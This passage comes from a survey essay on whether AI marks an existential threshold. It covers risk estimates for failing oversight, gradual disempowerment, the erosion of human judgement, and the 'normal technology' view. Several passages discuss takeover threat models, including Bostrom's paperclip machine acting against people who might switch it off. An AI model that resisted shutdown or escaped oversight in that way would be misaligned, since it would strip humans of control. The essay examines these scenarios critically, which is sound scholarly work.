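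The time frame raises the estimated risk of destruction more than any other assumption. If oversight has a one in a thousand chance of failing each year, it has a 95 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, and the risk of destruction is about 2 per cent with the other figures unchanged. Over 2,000 years, the chance that oversight lasts falls to 14 per cent, and the risk rises to about 31 per cent. Someone could therefore accept the argument and still not worry much about their grandchildren. The yearly risk might also fall as people learn to use AI to make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues expect that new abilities would still sometimes outpace the safeguards, and over thousands of years a few such periods might be enough.

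Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne later replied to their critics. Leonard Dung had pointed out that there may be other ways to survive, which would make their estimate only an upper bound. For example, if there were many powerful AI systems, the friendly ones might restrain the rest. The three accepted this but doubted that they had missed much. Rory Svarc had objected that conflict need not end in destruction, since states with opposing interests mostly coexist. They answered that states deter one another because they have roughly comparable power, and that humans could not deter a vastly more powerful machine. This answer works only if AI becomes that much more powerful, so it depends on something like Chalmers's third premise.

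### Decisive and accumulative risk

Ord writes that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", although any one generation has a low prior chance of living at such a moment. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis. Its best-known illustration is Bostrom's story of a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine is a threat to people, even without any hostility toward them, because they might switch it off and their bodies contain material it can use.

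Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, on which many smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock. In her imagined 2040, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into homes through networked fridges and mirrors, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news begin to riot, and governments busy with their own crises fail to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

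Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that today's world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how far a shock can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that a worldwide collapse would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe must be.

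The distinction still matters for policy. A decisive risk calls for strict control of the few developers who could cause it, much as states try to control nuclear material. For an accumulative risk, many regulators would need to share signs of strain, as financial regulators do. An accumulative risk is also harder to guard against with a precautionary rule such as Jonas's. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in an exchange with Cappelen and colleagues, observed that when a risk builds up slowly, no single step makes disaster much more likely, so such a rule never clearly applies.

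### Losing control without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which institutions keep running but stop serving people, whereas in Kasirzadeh's scenario they break down. Kulveit and his co-authors think economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because these institutions can't do without people. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she has money to spend because somebody needs her work. Governments have needed taxpayers and soldiers, which is partly why they built schools and extended the vote.

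This dependence would end if AI did the work. A company that insisted on human buyers and planners would lose business to one that didn't. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Managers, ministers and voters would hand over control one decision at a time, without any revolt by the machines. (Whether people should ever hand over such power became a public dispute among leaders of AI companies in 2026.)

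Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is booming by the usual measures.

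In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both this account and Kasirzadeh's treat technology as the force that drives history while people look on. He points out that the feedback in their scenarios always makes matters worse. In practice, people interpret what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than weavers could. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, which makes a "global and permanent" loss less likely. He thinks the largest upheaval may come from people's expectation of advanced AI, before it arrives.

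Part of this criticism is fair. Kulveit and colleagues explain that resistance might fail because companies that grow rich on AI could spend their money on influencing politics and culture, but they say little about why the companies should always win. Still, the machine-breakers lost, and Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in some field, though they note that New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They add that unrest in one country does little to restrain another.

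The history of successful protest may also be a poor guide. Workers in industrial countries eventually won votes, pensions and shorter hours, largely because factories and armies needed them. AI would remove that source of strength. If so, Jedlička is right that people can resist, but they are most likely to succeed while employers and governments still depend on their work.

### Bostrom's utopia

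Bostrom did more than almost anyone to spread the fear of superintelligence, but in *Deep Utopia* (2024) he supposes that the machines are safe, there is plenty for everyone, and people share it sensibly. He then asks what would give life a purpose.

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy". It is the easier part of the problem, because people could learn to enjoy their leisure. In "deep redundancy", technology also makes much leisure pointless. Nobody needs to exercise if a pill has the same effect on the body. Shopping is a waste of time if an AI system can predict the shopper's preferences more accurately than she can, and a conscientious parent might wonder whether a robot would bring up the child better.

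Bostrom thinks a good deal would be left. People could still feel pleasure, which he takes very seriously, and have rich experiences of beauty or understanding. They could do things for their own sake and give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. Nobody needs the ball to be in the hole, but a golfer's aim is to get it there with a club, so sending a machine wouldn't count. Other purposes come from ties to people and traditions. A person may have to do something herself to keep a promise to a friend or honour the memory of a dead grandmother.

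Chess has thrived even though no human can now beat the best programs, which supports the example of games. But games are a weaker replacement for work that others depend on. Even if her patients are better off, a surgeon they no longer need has lost something she can't regain by playing golf well.

To the people living in it, the utopia in Bostrom's book could look just like relative disempowerment, with wealthy people playing golf while machines run the world. The difference is whether people could still change the arrangement if they came to dislike it. The book doesn't explain how they would keep that power, because Bostrom mostly assumes that politics has gone well.

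### Whether mortality is a defect

In "The Existential Roots of Existential Risk", a chapter of *Calamity Theory* (2021), Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods complain that scholars of existential risk never discuss what "existential" means. For existentialist philosophers, human beings are fragile, depend on one another, know that they will die, and have to make sense of their lives under those conditions. Heidegger called the resulting attitude "care". Schuster and Woods think Bostrom treats these conditions as faults for superintelligence to correct. They argue that the future of humanity would then be "not to be human anymore", so people trying to protect humanity would abolish part of it.

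Bostrom's 2013 list of existential catastrophes supports them on one point. It includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest possible control over nature. If people freely decided to stay mortal and live modestly for as long as the Earth allowed, that choice might well count as an existential catastrophe.

Schuster and Woods discuss a reply by the philosopher Ray Brassier, who asks why it should be reasonable to accept birth, suffering and death as unalterable facts. People have already altered them a great deal. Before modern medicine, nearly half of all children did not reach adulthood, and hardly anyone thinks that parents have become less human, or love their children less, now that most survive. Anyone who defends human limits therefore has to say which ones matter and why. Schuster and Woods answer that nobody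 is obliged to remake themselves in the name of reason. That is true, but it doesn't show that wanting to live much longer is a mistake.

Trying to prevent extinction also doesn't commit anyone to abolishing death. Ord's definition leaves open what humanity should do with its potential, and people who think a mortal life is best have as much reason as Bostrom to want mortals to go on existing. They may have more reason than he does to worry about humans losing control, because humans would then no longer decide which limits to keep.

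## The view that AI wears away human judgement

Some writers who see an existential danger in AI expect people to survive and keep the formal power to make decisions. They worry that people will become worse at deciding, or will stop forming their own views. They see this as a danger to the character of human existence, and think it could come from AI that does exactly what its users ask.

### Eisikovits on practice

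Nir Eisikovits argues in a Scientific American essay that people who leave judgements to algorithms get worse at judging. He uses "judging" to mean weighing the particulars of a case, as a manager does when choosing between two applicants with different strengths. His argument depends on the idea that judgement comes from practice. Aristotle made the same point about character, writing that people become builders by building and become just people by doing just things.

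His claim that recommendation systems reduce lucky discoveries is probably weaker. Such a system can lead a teenager in Ohio to Malian guitar music that no shop near him stocked, and it would be hard to show that people made more lucky discoveries when there were three television channels.

Eisikovits also worries about critical thinking, which universities teach partly by setting essays that a chatbot can now write. This claim looks stronger. The Harvard economist David Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, describes a course at Brown University whose professor had banned AI. The students averaged 96 per cent on a take-home midterm. After the professor announced that the final would be in person, many students dropped the course, and the average on the final was 49 per cent. The final may have been harder, but the gap is so large that the midterm can't have measured much of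 what the students could do alone. Teachers can still have students write in the classroom, but a supervised hour is a poor substitute for a week spent working on an argument.

### Vallor on the word "superhuman"

People may also give up their judgement because they have come to think little of it. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) blames this on the way people talk about AI. At a conference in 2023, she questioned Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist who warns that humans may lose control to "superhuman" AI. She asked him how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could be superhuman just because it solves problems faster. She agrees with Bengio that powerful and unreliable systems need much better governance, but thinks he can argue for it without calling them "superhuman".

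Vallor bases her argument on a change in what AI developers say they want to build. An older goal was a machine that nobody could tell apart from a human mind, whereas OpenAI's charter describes its goal as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In a passage reposted by the newsletter Naavi, Vallor argues that this reduces human intelligence to what the market will pay for, so that a machine counts as superhuman once its paid output is faster and better than a person's. By that standard, a night nurse who sits for twenty minutes with a frightened patient would count as slow on her rounds. Even when the person outperforms the machine, the comparison treats people only as performers of tasks.

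AI has become far more capable since Vallor wrote, but her argument still holds, because she can accept that a machine outperforms any person at many tasks and still deny that it is more than a person. A better objection is that cranes have superhuman strength, and nobody thinks less of people for it. Vallor could reply that employers once valued dockers for how much they could lift, and that dockers lost their standing when cranes and containers arrived. Calling a machine "superhuman" does harm where people already measure one another by output, which Arendt thought modern societies had learned to do.

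### Koralus on "autocomplete for life"

The Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus describes how people might hand over their judgement while feeling more effective than ever. In a 2026 lecture, printed as the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI*, he distinguishes agency, the ability to take effective means to one's ends, from autonomy, which requires that the judgements behind those ends and means are one's own.

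People will use AI more and more, Koralus argues, because they have to keep up with others who use it. They also gain more from it the earlier they let it into their thinking. Giving an AI system a broad goal often works better than directing every step, and it then seems obvious to let the system suggest the options too. At some point the person is only approving what comes up, and has switched on a kind of "autocomplete for life". Someone who refuses AI keeps their autonomy but gets less done, so each choice has a cost. Koralus sees a small version of this in online video, where people who never meant to spend half an hour watching cats do so anyway. (He isn't recommending abstinence. He began the lecture by explaining that he had worked out what he thought was most significant in conversation with two AI systems.)

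His remedy is to build AI that behaves like a good partner in a philosophical discussion. When a friend's questions change someone's mind, the new view is still that person's own. But sophists, the paid teachers of persuasion whom Plato attacked, asked questions too. Koralus thinks a philosopher differs from a sophist in seeking the truth, not in asking a particular sequence of questions. He suggests that AI may need some autonomy of its own if people are to keep theirs, since only something with a good deal of autonomy can seek the truth.

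That suggestion would alarm anyone who fears losing control of AI, and it may not be necessary. A chess problem has no aims, yet it can make a person think hard and reach their own conclusion. It might be enough for the designers to care about truth and for the user to do some of the thinking. But Koralus is right that the aim matters, because a company that earns money from attention has a reason to build the sophist.

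### Leo XIV on a choice and a tool

Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a papal letter on Church teaching, opens by claiming that humanity faces "a pivotal choice". Humanity can build a new Tower of Babel, the biblical tower meant to reach heaven, or build a city as the Israelites rebuilt Jerusalem. Yet he heads a later passage on AI "A valuable tool that requires vigilance". The two descriptions seem hard to reconcile, since humanity doesn't usually face a pivotal choice over a tool.

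Leo can hold both because the choice is about the standard people use to judge things, and AI is only one of those things. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, a Vatican department, describes the choice as one between taking technology and progress as the only principles of civilisation and putting the dignity of the person at the centre, with technical progress reduced to an instrument. Leo seems to think technology is a tool only as long as people keep it one, whereas the instrumental view holds that it is a tool whatever people think of it.

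Leo calls the alternative the "technocratic paradigm", a phrase he takes from his predecessor Francis. ICLRS's commentary *Building Babel or Rebuilding Jerusalem* quotes his explanation that efficiency, control and profit alone then shape decisions, and technology becomes "the standard by which everything is judged". A hospital can use AI as a tool to read scans without living by this paradigm, but it would be living by it if it treated or turned away patients purely according to a forecast of what they would cost, even if the forecasts were accurate. Leo plainly thinks AI raises the stakes, but he is probably not claiming that it creates a threshold, because the choice he describes is as old as Babel.

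Leo also criticises transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits such as ageing by technical means, and posthumanism, some forms of which favour replacing humanity. This fills a gap in Eisikovits's argument, because a transhumanist can answer the worry that people lose abilities to AI by offering them better ones. Leo replies that human limits are part of human grandeur. The Immanent Frame, a journal on religion and public life, sums up this side of the letter with the remark that "you cannot optimize your way to love". Presenting the letter in Rome, Cardinal Fernandez (2026) drew attention to the people Leo names in support, among them Mother Teresa, Marie Curie and Maximilian Kolbe, and to the parents and nurses he calls "martyrs of everyday life". Kolbe was a priest who volunteered to die in another prisoner's place at Auschwitz. He is admired for that sacrifice rather than for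 his performance at a task, and a being that could not die could not have made it.

Curie is an awkward example, because her work on radium helped doctors treat cancer and so push back a human limit. The Catholic Church also runs thousands of hospitals. Leo therefore needs to distinguish limits that medicine may overcome from limits that people should keep, much as Schuster and Woods did. He can base the distinction on the belief that people are made in the image of God, but that won't persuade anyone who doesn't share it. Kolbe's case suggests a secular argument, that courage and sacrifice are possible only for someone who has something to lose.

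### Doctors who work with AI

None of these writers measured a loss of judgement. The best evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. AI can analyse the same video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors do worse without AI after getting used to it. In that study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. They counted only the 1,443 colonoscopies that the 19 experienced doctors did without AI. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. If the drop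 is real, the doctors missed growths that they would have caught before.

But nobody randomly assigned doctors or patients to the earlier or later period, so the two patient groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The season also changed, and three months is a short time.

A newer trial points the other way. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a measure that tracks the adenoma rate.

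| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for factors such as patients' ages, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first period and the last among either experienced or less experienced doctors, and so no clear sign of lost skill or lasting learning. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss, and the result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a true fall to roughly 23 per cent. Those doctors had also gained nothing from AI while they used it, so they may never have relied on it.

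Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors did their unassisted procedures during the same months that they used AI for others, and may have got used to relying on it to point things out. That habit could fade once the AI was removed permanently, as it was in Norway. Learning with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better later results among trainees who had learned with AI, though it studied only six doctors.

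### Students who learn with AI

Unlike an experienced doctor, who already has a skill to lose, a student may never acquire one. Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which students who leave part of the thinking to AI may be freer to explore, but may also avoid effort they would have learned from.

Much of the research on this is poor. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that 39 papers have pooled the results of earlier studies, and all found that AI brings substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found serious flaws in every one. In one of the underlying studies, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no sessions, so the study could not separate the effect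 of AI from the effect of extra teaching.

In Stanford SCALE's review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on 1,686 papers, of which only 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. From those 52, they conclude that students are more likely to learn when they use AI to understand something than when they have it do their work, although neither use improves learning consistently.

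In the best-known experiment that proponents of this view cite, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish high-school students a chatbot for practising mathematics. The students solved more practice problems with it, but on a later exam without it they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without AI. Students whose chatbot withheld the answers and gave hints written with teachers did not do worse on the exam.

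Another of the studies looked at students' ordinary use of an online mathematics platform. Students can easily paste a word problem into ChatGPT, but a problem built around a graph is harder to copy. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising word problems relative to graph problems, and they also did relatively worse on word problems in supervised tests. This is close to what Eisikovits predicted, since they did worse on the kind of problem they had practised less.

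Other experiments found gains in learning. When 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical subject, those with AI knew more than those with traditional resources, both immediately afterwards and a week later. The gains seemed to last better among students who had mainly asked for explanations rather than drafts, but the students had chosen how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Another trial casts doubt on whether struggling helps students learn. Students who got the answer and an explanation immediately learned more than those whose chatbot made them work through hints first.

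Deming read 75 studies, including some of the same ones, and counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. He had been pessimistic in January but changed his mind. AI evidently doesn't have to weaken learning, and much depends on how people use it. But Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether gains last for long, and Eisikovits is concerned with habits that form over years. Walker and colleagues also report that students often have a better experience with AI even when they learn no more from it, and students who can't tell that they are learning less have no reason to change what they do.

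### Writing and calculators

The usual reply is that people had similar worries about earlier technologies, such as writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king warns that writing will weaken memory and make people seem wise when they are not. He was probably right that people would memorise less, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get that memory back.

Teachers and parents raised a similar alarm about pocket calculators. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies in 1986 and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills, though American fourth-graders, aged about nine or ten, were an exception. So a tool that does part of the work need not destroy the skill, provided schools keep teaching it.

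These cases show that losing a skill can be worthwhile, but AI, unlike either tool, can take over judgement as well. A shopkeeper who leaves the arithmetic to a calculator still decides what to multiply, and still notices that 400 pounds is too much for a bag of apples. An AI system can also choose which sum to do and check whether the answer makes sense. Socrates also complained in the *Phaedrus* that a written text only repeats itself when questioned. Readers therefore had to work out the rest on their own. A chatbot answers follow-up questions, which makes it more useful for teaching than a written text but removes one of the things that kept readers thinking.

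### Whether people can give up judgement

Judgement may not be a single capacity that could wear away. Eisikovits moves from hiring and lending to choosing a film, as though practice at one kept people good at the others. The study of literacy among the Vai gives some reason to doubt this, since reading and writing made people better at the particular tasks they used the script for and at little else. If judgement works the same way, a woman who lets an algorithm choose her films will get worse at choosing films but no worse at judging her friends. The losses would then be limited to the areas of life people handed over, though they could still add up if people handed over enough of them.

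Some judgement is also worth giving up. William Grove and colleagues (2000) gathered 136 studies in which experts and statistical formulas made the same kinds of prediction, such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The experts clearly did better in only eight. When a formula judges borrowers more accurately than a bank manager, and perhaps more fairly, the benefit to the people he would have turned away matters more than his loss of practice.

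That argument works where there is a result to check, such as whether the borrower repaid. It fails for many of the decisions people care about most. No later event shows whether a man was right to forgive his brother, or how much a town should spend on its old people. Part of the point of these decisions is that the people concerned make up their own minds, so excellent advice can inform their judgement but can't replace it. Autonomy in Koralus's sense matters most here. People can lose it without any new technology. In 1784 Kant mocked people who let a book think for them, a pastor be their conscience and a doctor choose their diet, and he blamed laziness and cowardice. AI makes it easier to hand over judgement in this way, at any hour and on any subject.

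For this to be a threshold, the loss would also have to be irreversible, and in ordinary trades people can often reverse it. In 2013 the American aviation regulator advised airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, after flight data showed an increase in manual flying errors. Airlines could do this because someone had measured the errors and plenty of pilots still knew how to fly without the autopilot. If a generation grew up asking AI whom to trust and what to want, there would be no comparable data to reveal a problem, and the people most likely to notice it would be older people who had grown up without AI.

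## The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to adjust to AI slowly and unevenly, much as airlines adjusted to the autopilot. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, *AI as Normal Technology*, is now probably the best-known version of the continuity view.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that AI today is a tool. The prediction is that people will be able to keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs, and that its large economic effects will take decades. The prescription is that governments and companies should treat AI as they have treated other powerful technologies. Someone can accept some of these claims without the rest, for example by agreeing that the AI of 2025 was a tool but doubting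 that its successors will be.

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They argue against people who think of AI as something like a separate species, whether with hope or dread. They also limit how far ahead they look. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would be like, but futile to try to predict computers. Their forecast stops well short of the thousands of years that Cappelen and colleagues consider, so both views could be right.

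### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor take their account of how technology changes society from diffusion theory, the study of how inventions come into general use. They divide the process into four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can proceed.

In the case of a law firm, researchers first invent a language model that can read contracts. A software company then turns it into a product that works with the firm's files and keeps clients' information confidential. Some of the lawyers start using it and find out when they can trust it. Most of the economic effect comes in the last stage, when the firm adapts, perhaps by charging a fixed fee instead of billing by the hour, and the courts write rules for AI-drafted documents.

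Invention can be slow because researchers crowd around popular ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades. They also cite a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining recognition in fields that publish more papers. This is the least important of the limits they describe, because they think AI's effects would be gradual even if its methods improved arbitrarily fast.

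Products take time to develop because a model that can do a task may not do it reliably. Early users then need time to change their habits. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Adaptation is even slower and harder to predict because it often requires many organisations to act together. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

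### How factories electrified

Their main example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David analysed in 1990 to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories in 1899 and did not reach half until the 1920s.

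In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Since every machine had to be near a shaft, owners built several cramped storeys instead of one long floor. When they first bought electric motors, many used them to turn the old shafts, with one motor for each group of machines. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains that this "group drive" left the factory's design unchanged and brought almost no measurable gain. The gain came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Without the shafts, owners could build light single-storey sheds, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

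David thought the delay was largely rational, since it didn't pay to tear down working factories to build better ones. Managers also had to discover the new layouts by trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor add that workers in the new factories had more freedom to make decisions, so firms had to hire and train differently. Productivity growth in manufacturing jumped in the 1920s, some forty years after Edison's power stations, and David attributed about half of the jump to the new motors.

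David warned against taking his comparison between motors and computers too literally, and the same warning applies to AI. A law firm can install a chatbot without replacing its building. Its contracts, its insurance and the habits of its senior partners can slow adoption as old equipment does, but the lifespan of a brick building doesn't tell us how long these will last. The example shows convincingly that a great invention can take forty years to pay off, but it is weaker evidence that AI will take that long.

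### Capability and reliability

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the gap between capability and reliability with two systems that learned in a similar way. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved by driving, collecting data and driving again, but this took more than two decades. Because a mistake on the road can kill someone, developers could expand testing only a little each round.

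The gap matters especially for AI agents. An agent that gets each step of a task right 95 per cent of the time will complete a ten-step task without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). That may be good enough for a programmer who can test the result, but not for someone who wants a holiday booked without having to check every reservation.

"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that tests of AI exaggerate its usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam. But the exam measures knowledge of the law, which language models are good at, more than it measures a lawyer's work, such as preparing a filing when reasonable colleagues disagree about strategy. The paper argues that the easier a task is to score, the less it usually resembles professional work.

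### Intelligence and power

The gorilla problem starts from the idea that intelligence put humans in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that what matters is power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today differ little in their biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. The difference lies in their knowledge and tools, and AI is one more tool. (Stiegler would have agreed about the tools, though not that they leave their users much the same.)

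On this account, the feared loss of control would happen in two steps. Rising capability gives AI systems power, and the powerful systems then act against people. Those who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, which means giving the systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they want to stop capable systems from getting power. For example, a bank's AI might be better than any human at spotting fraud and still be unable to move money without a clerk's approval.

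Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI with familiar methods from engineering and computer security, such as audits, automatic cut-offs and giving each program only the access it needs. More and more jobs would consist of controlling AI, much as industrialisation turned many manual workers into machine operators. They think alignment is a poor defence against misuse. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but an email provider's filter may be able to.

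The weak point is the clerk, because each approval takes time and a rival bank that does without it will be faster. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes this pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that badly controlled AI makes too many costly errors to be good business, and that doctors, for example, also face malpractice suits, professional codes and rules for medical devices. This is a good answer while the AI makes more mistakes than the clerk. If it came to make far fewer, banks would have a commercial reason to remove her, and only law or custom would keep her there.

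### Policy for an uncertain future

Many people who expect superintelligence want non-proliferation, which would keep the most powerful AI in few hands, for example through licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A handful of companies would hold a great deal of power, a single flaw in their systems could affect everybody, and those who defend hospitals and power grids might lose useful tools. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

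Kapoor and Narayanan defended this view in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson calls their original essay one of the best things he has read about AI, and agrees that the effects on jobs will be slow. But he thinks AI's dangers are abnormal and may justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't need to reorganise a company before doing damage. Their case for safety therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

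Kapoor and Narayanan's best example comes from software security. Programs that search automatically for security flaws have outperformed unaided experts for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that teenagers could take down major websites during the transition. They also argue that non-proliferation worked fairly well for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they think restrictions could delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months at most. For biological attacks, they recommend controls at later stages, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

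Resilience suits harms that a society can survive and learn from. A company can repair its software after a worm gets in, and the next worm will do less damage. But a society might not recover from an engineered plague, and Jonas treated irreversible losses differently from all others for this reason. Screening DNA orders is sensible either way, but someone who gives even a small probability to extinction will also want the few extra months to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan don't entirely disagree, since they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that their own policy needs a government that can pass laws, fund agencies and make them cooperate, which the American government has lately not done well.

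### Later clarifications

The word "normal" caused a lot of trouble. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review work they like, predicted that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that nobody would have seen what they were arguing against. They reduce their thesis to the causal claim that a long chain of events lies between a more capable model and any effect on society, so people have many chances to intervene. They call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology.

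Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why AI seems to be spreading faster than they think it is. In the 1990s, people heard about the internet years before they could afford a computer, and had time to get used to it at work or at a friend's house. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so people have to decide immediately whether to use it. They mostly decide not to, but having to decide is tiring and makes the change feel enormous.

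Events can't refute the near-tautology that AI is a normal technology, which is a drawback in a theory about the future, but Narayanan and Kapoor attach predictions to it that could turn out false. They also admitted in a footnote to the guide that they were more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself. By July 2026 this exception had become part of the main argument. In a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

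In the same talk, Narayanan described AI as transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank above electricity. Anyone who thinks industrialisation changed the basic conditions of human life could therefore accept Narayanan's whole argument and still call AI a threshold. He mainly disagrees with people who expect the change to be sudden or beyond human control.

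### Whether AI belongs with electricity

The 2026 reply *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor should have compared AI's adoption with that of search engines, social media and smartphones, rather than the personal computer. They had noted that 40 per cent of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas 20 per cent took up the personal computer within three. They discounted this difference because computers were expensive and because many people who try AI hardly use it. Surveys of adults also leave out the AI that companies run inside their own software, and probably miss the heaviest users.

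Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered part of this. A social network grows slowly at first because it is of little use until a person's friends have joined, whereas ChatGPT was useful from the first day. They also distinguish having access to AI from relying on it. Most American doctors now say they use AI, but the guide points out that this includes transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

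The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that in August 2024, when about 40 per cent of adults used AI, it assisted with between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all working hours. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view for 2024. But hours of human use are becoming a worse measure of how much AI is used, because an agent can work while its user sleeps. The objection about heavy use has therefore become stronger as agents have improved.

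A more serious objection is that diffusion theory assumes humans do the adapting. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's files, draft the new procedures and answer the staff's questions about them. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that social media companies still needed on the order of a million lines of code around their recommendation models, much of it written by hand. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* responds that AI now writes about 90 per cent of the code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If so, one of the four speed limits has already loosened a good deal.

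They answer that the tightest limits lie outside the technology, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. In law, each side can use AI to produce more documents for the other to read, which makes both busier and helps nobody. This argument is persuasive for hospitals and courts, where outsiders set the rules, but less so for a new company that relies on agents from the start and has no old procedures to replace. David found something similar with electricity, whose early benefits went mainly to fast-growing industries that were building new factories anyway.

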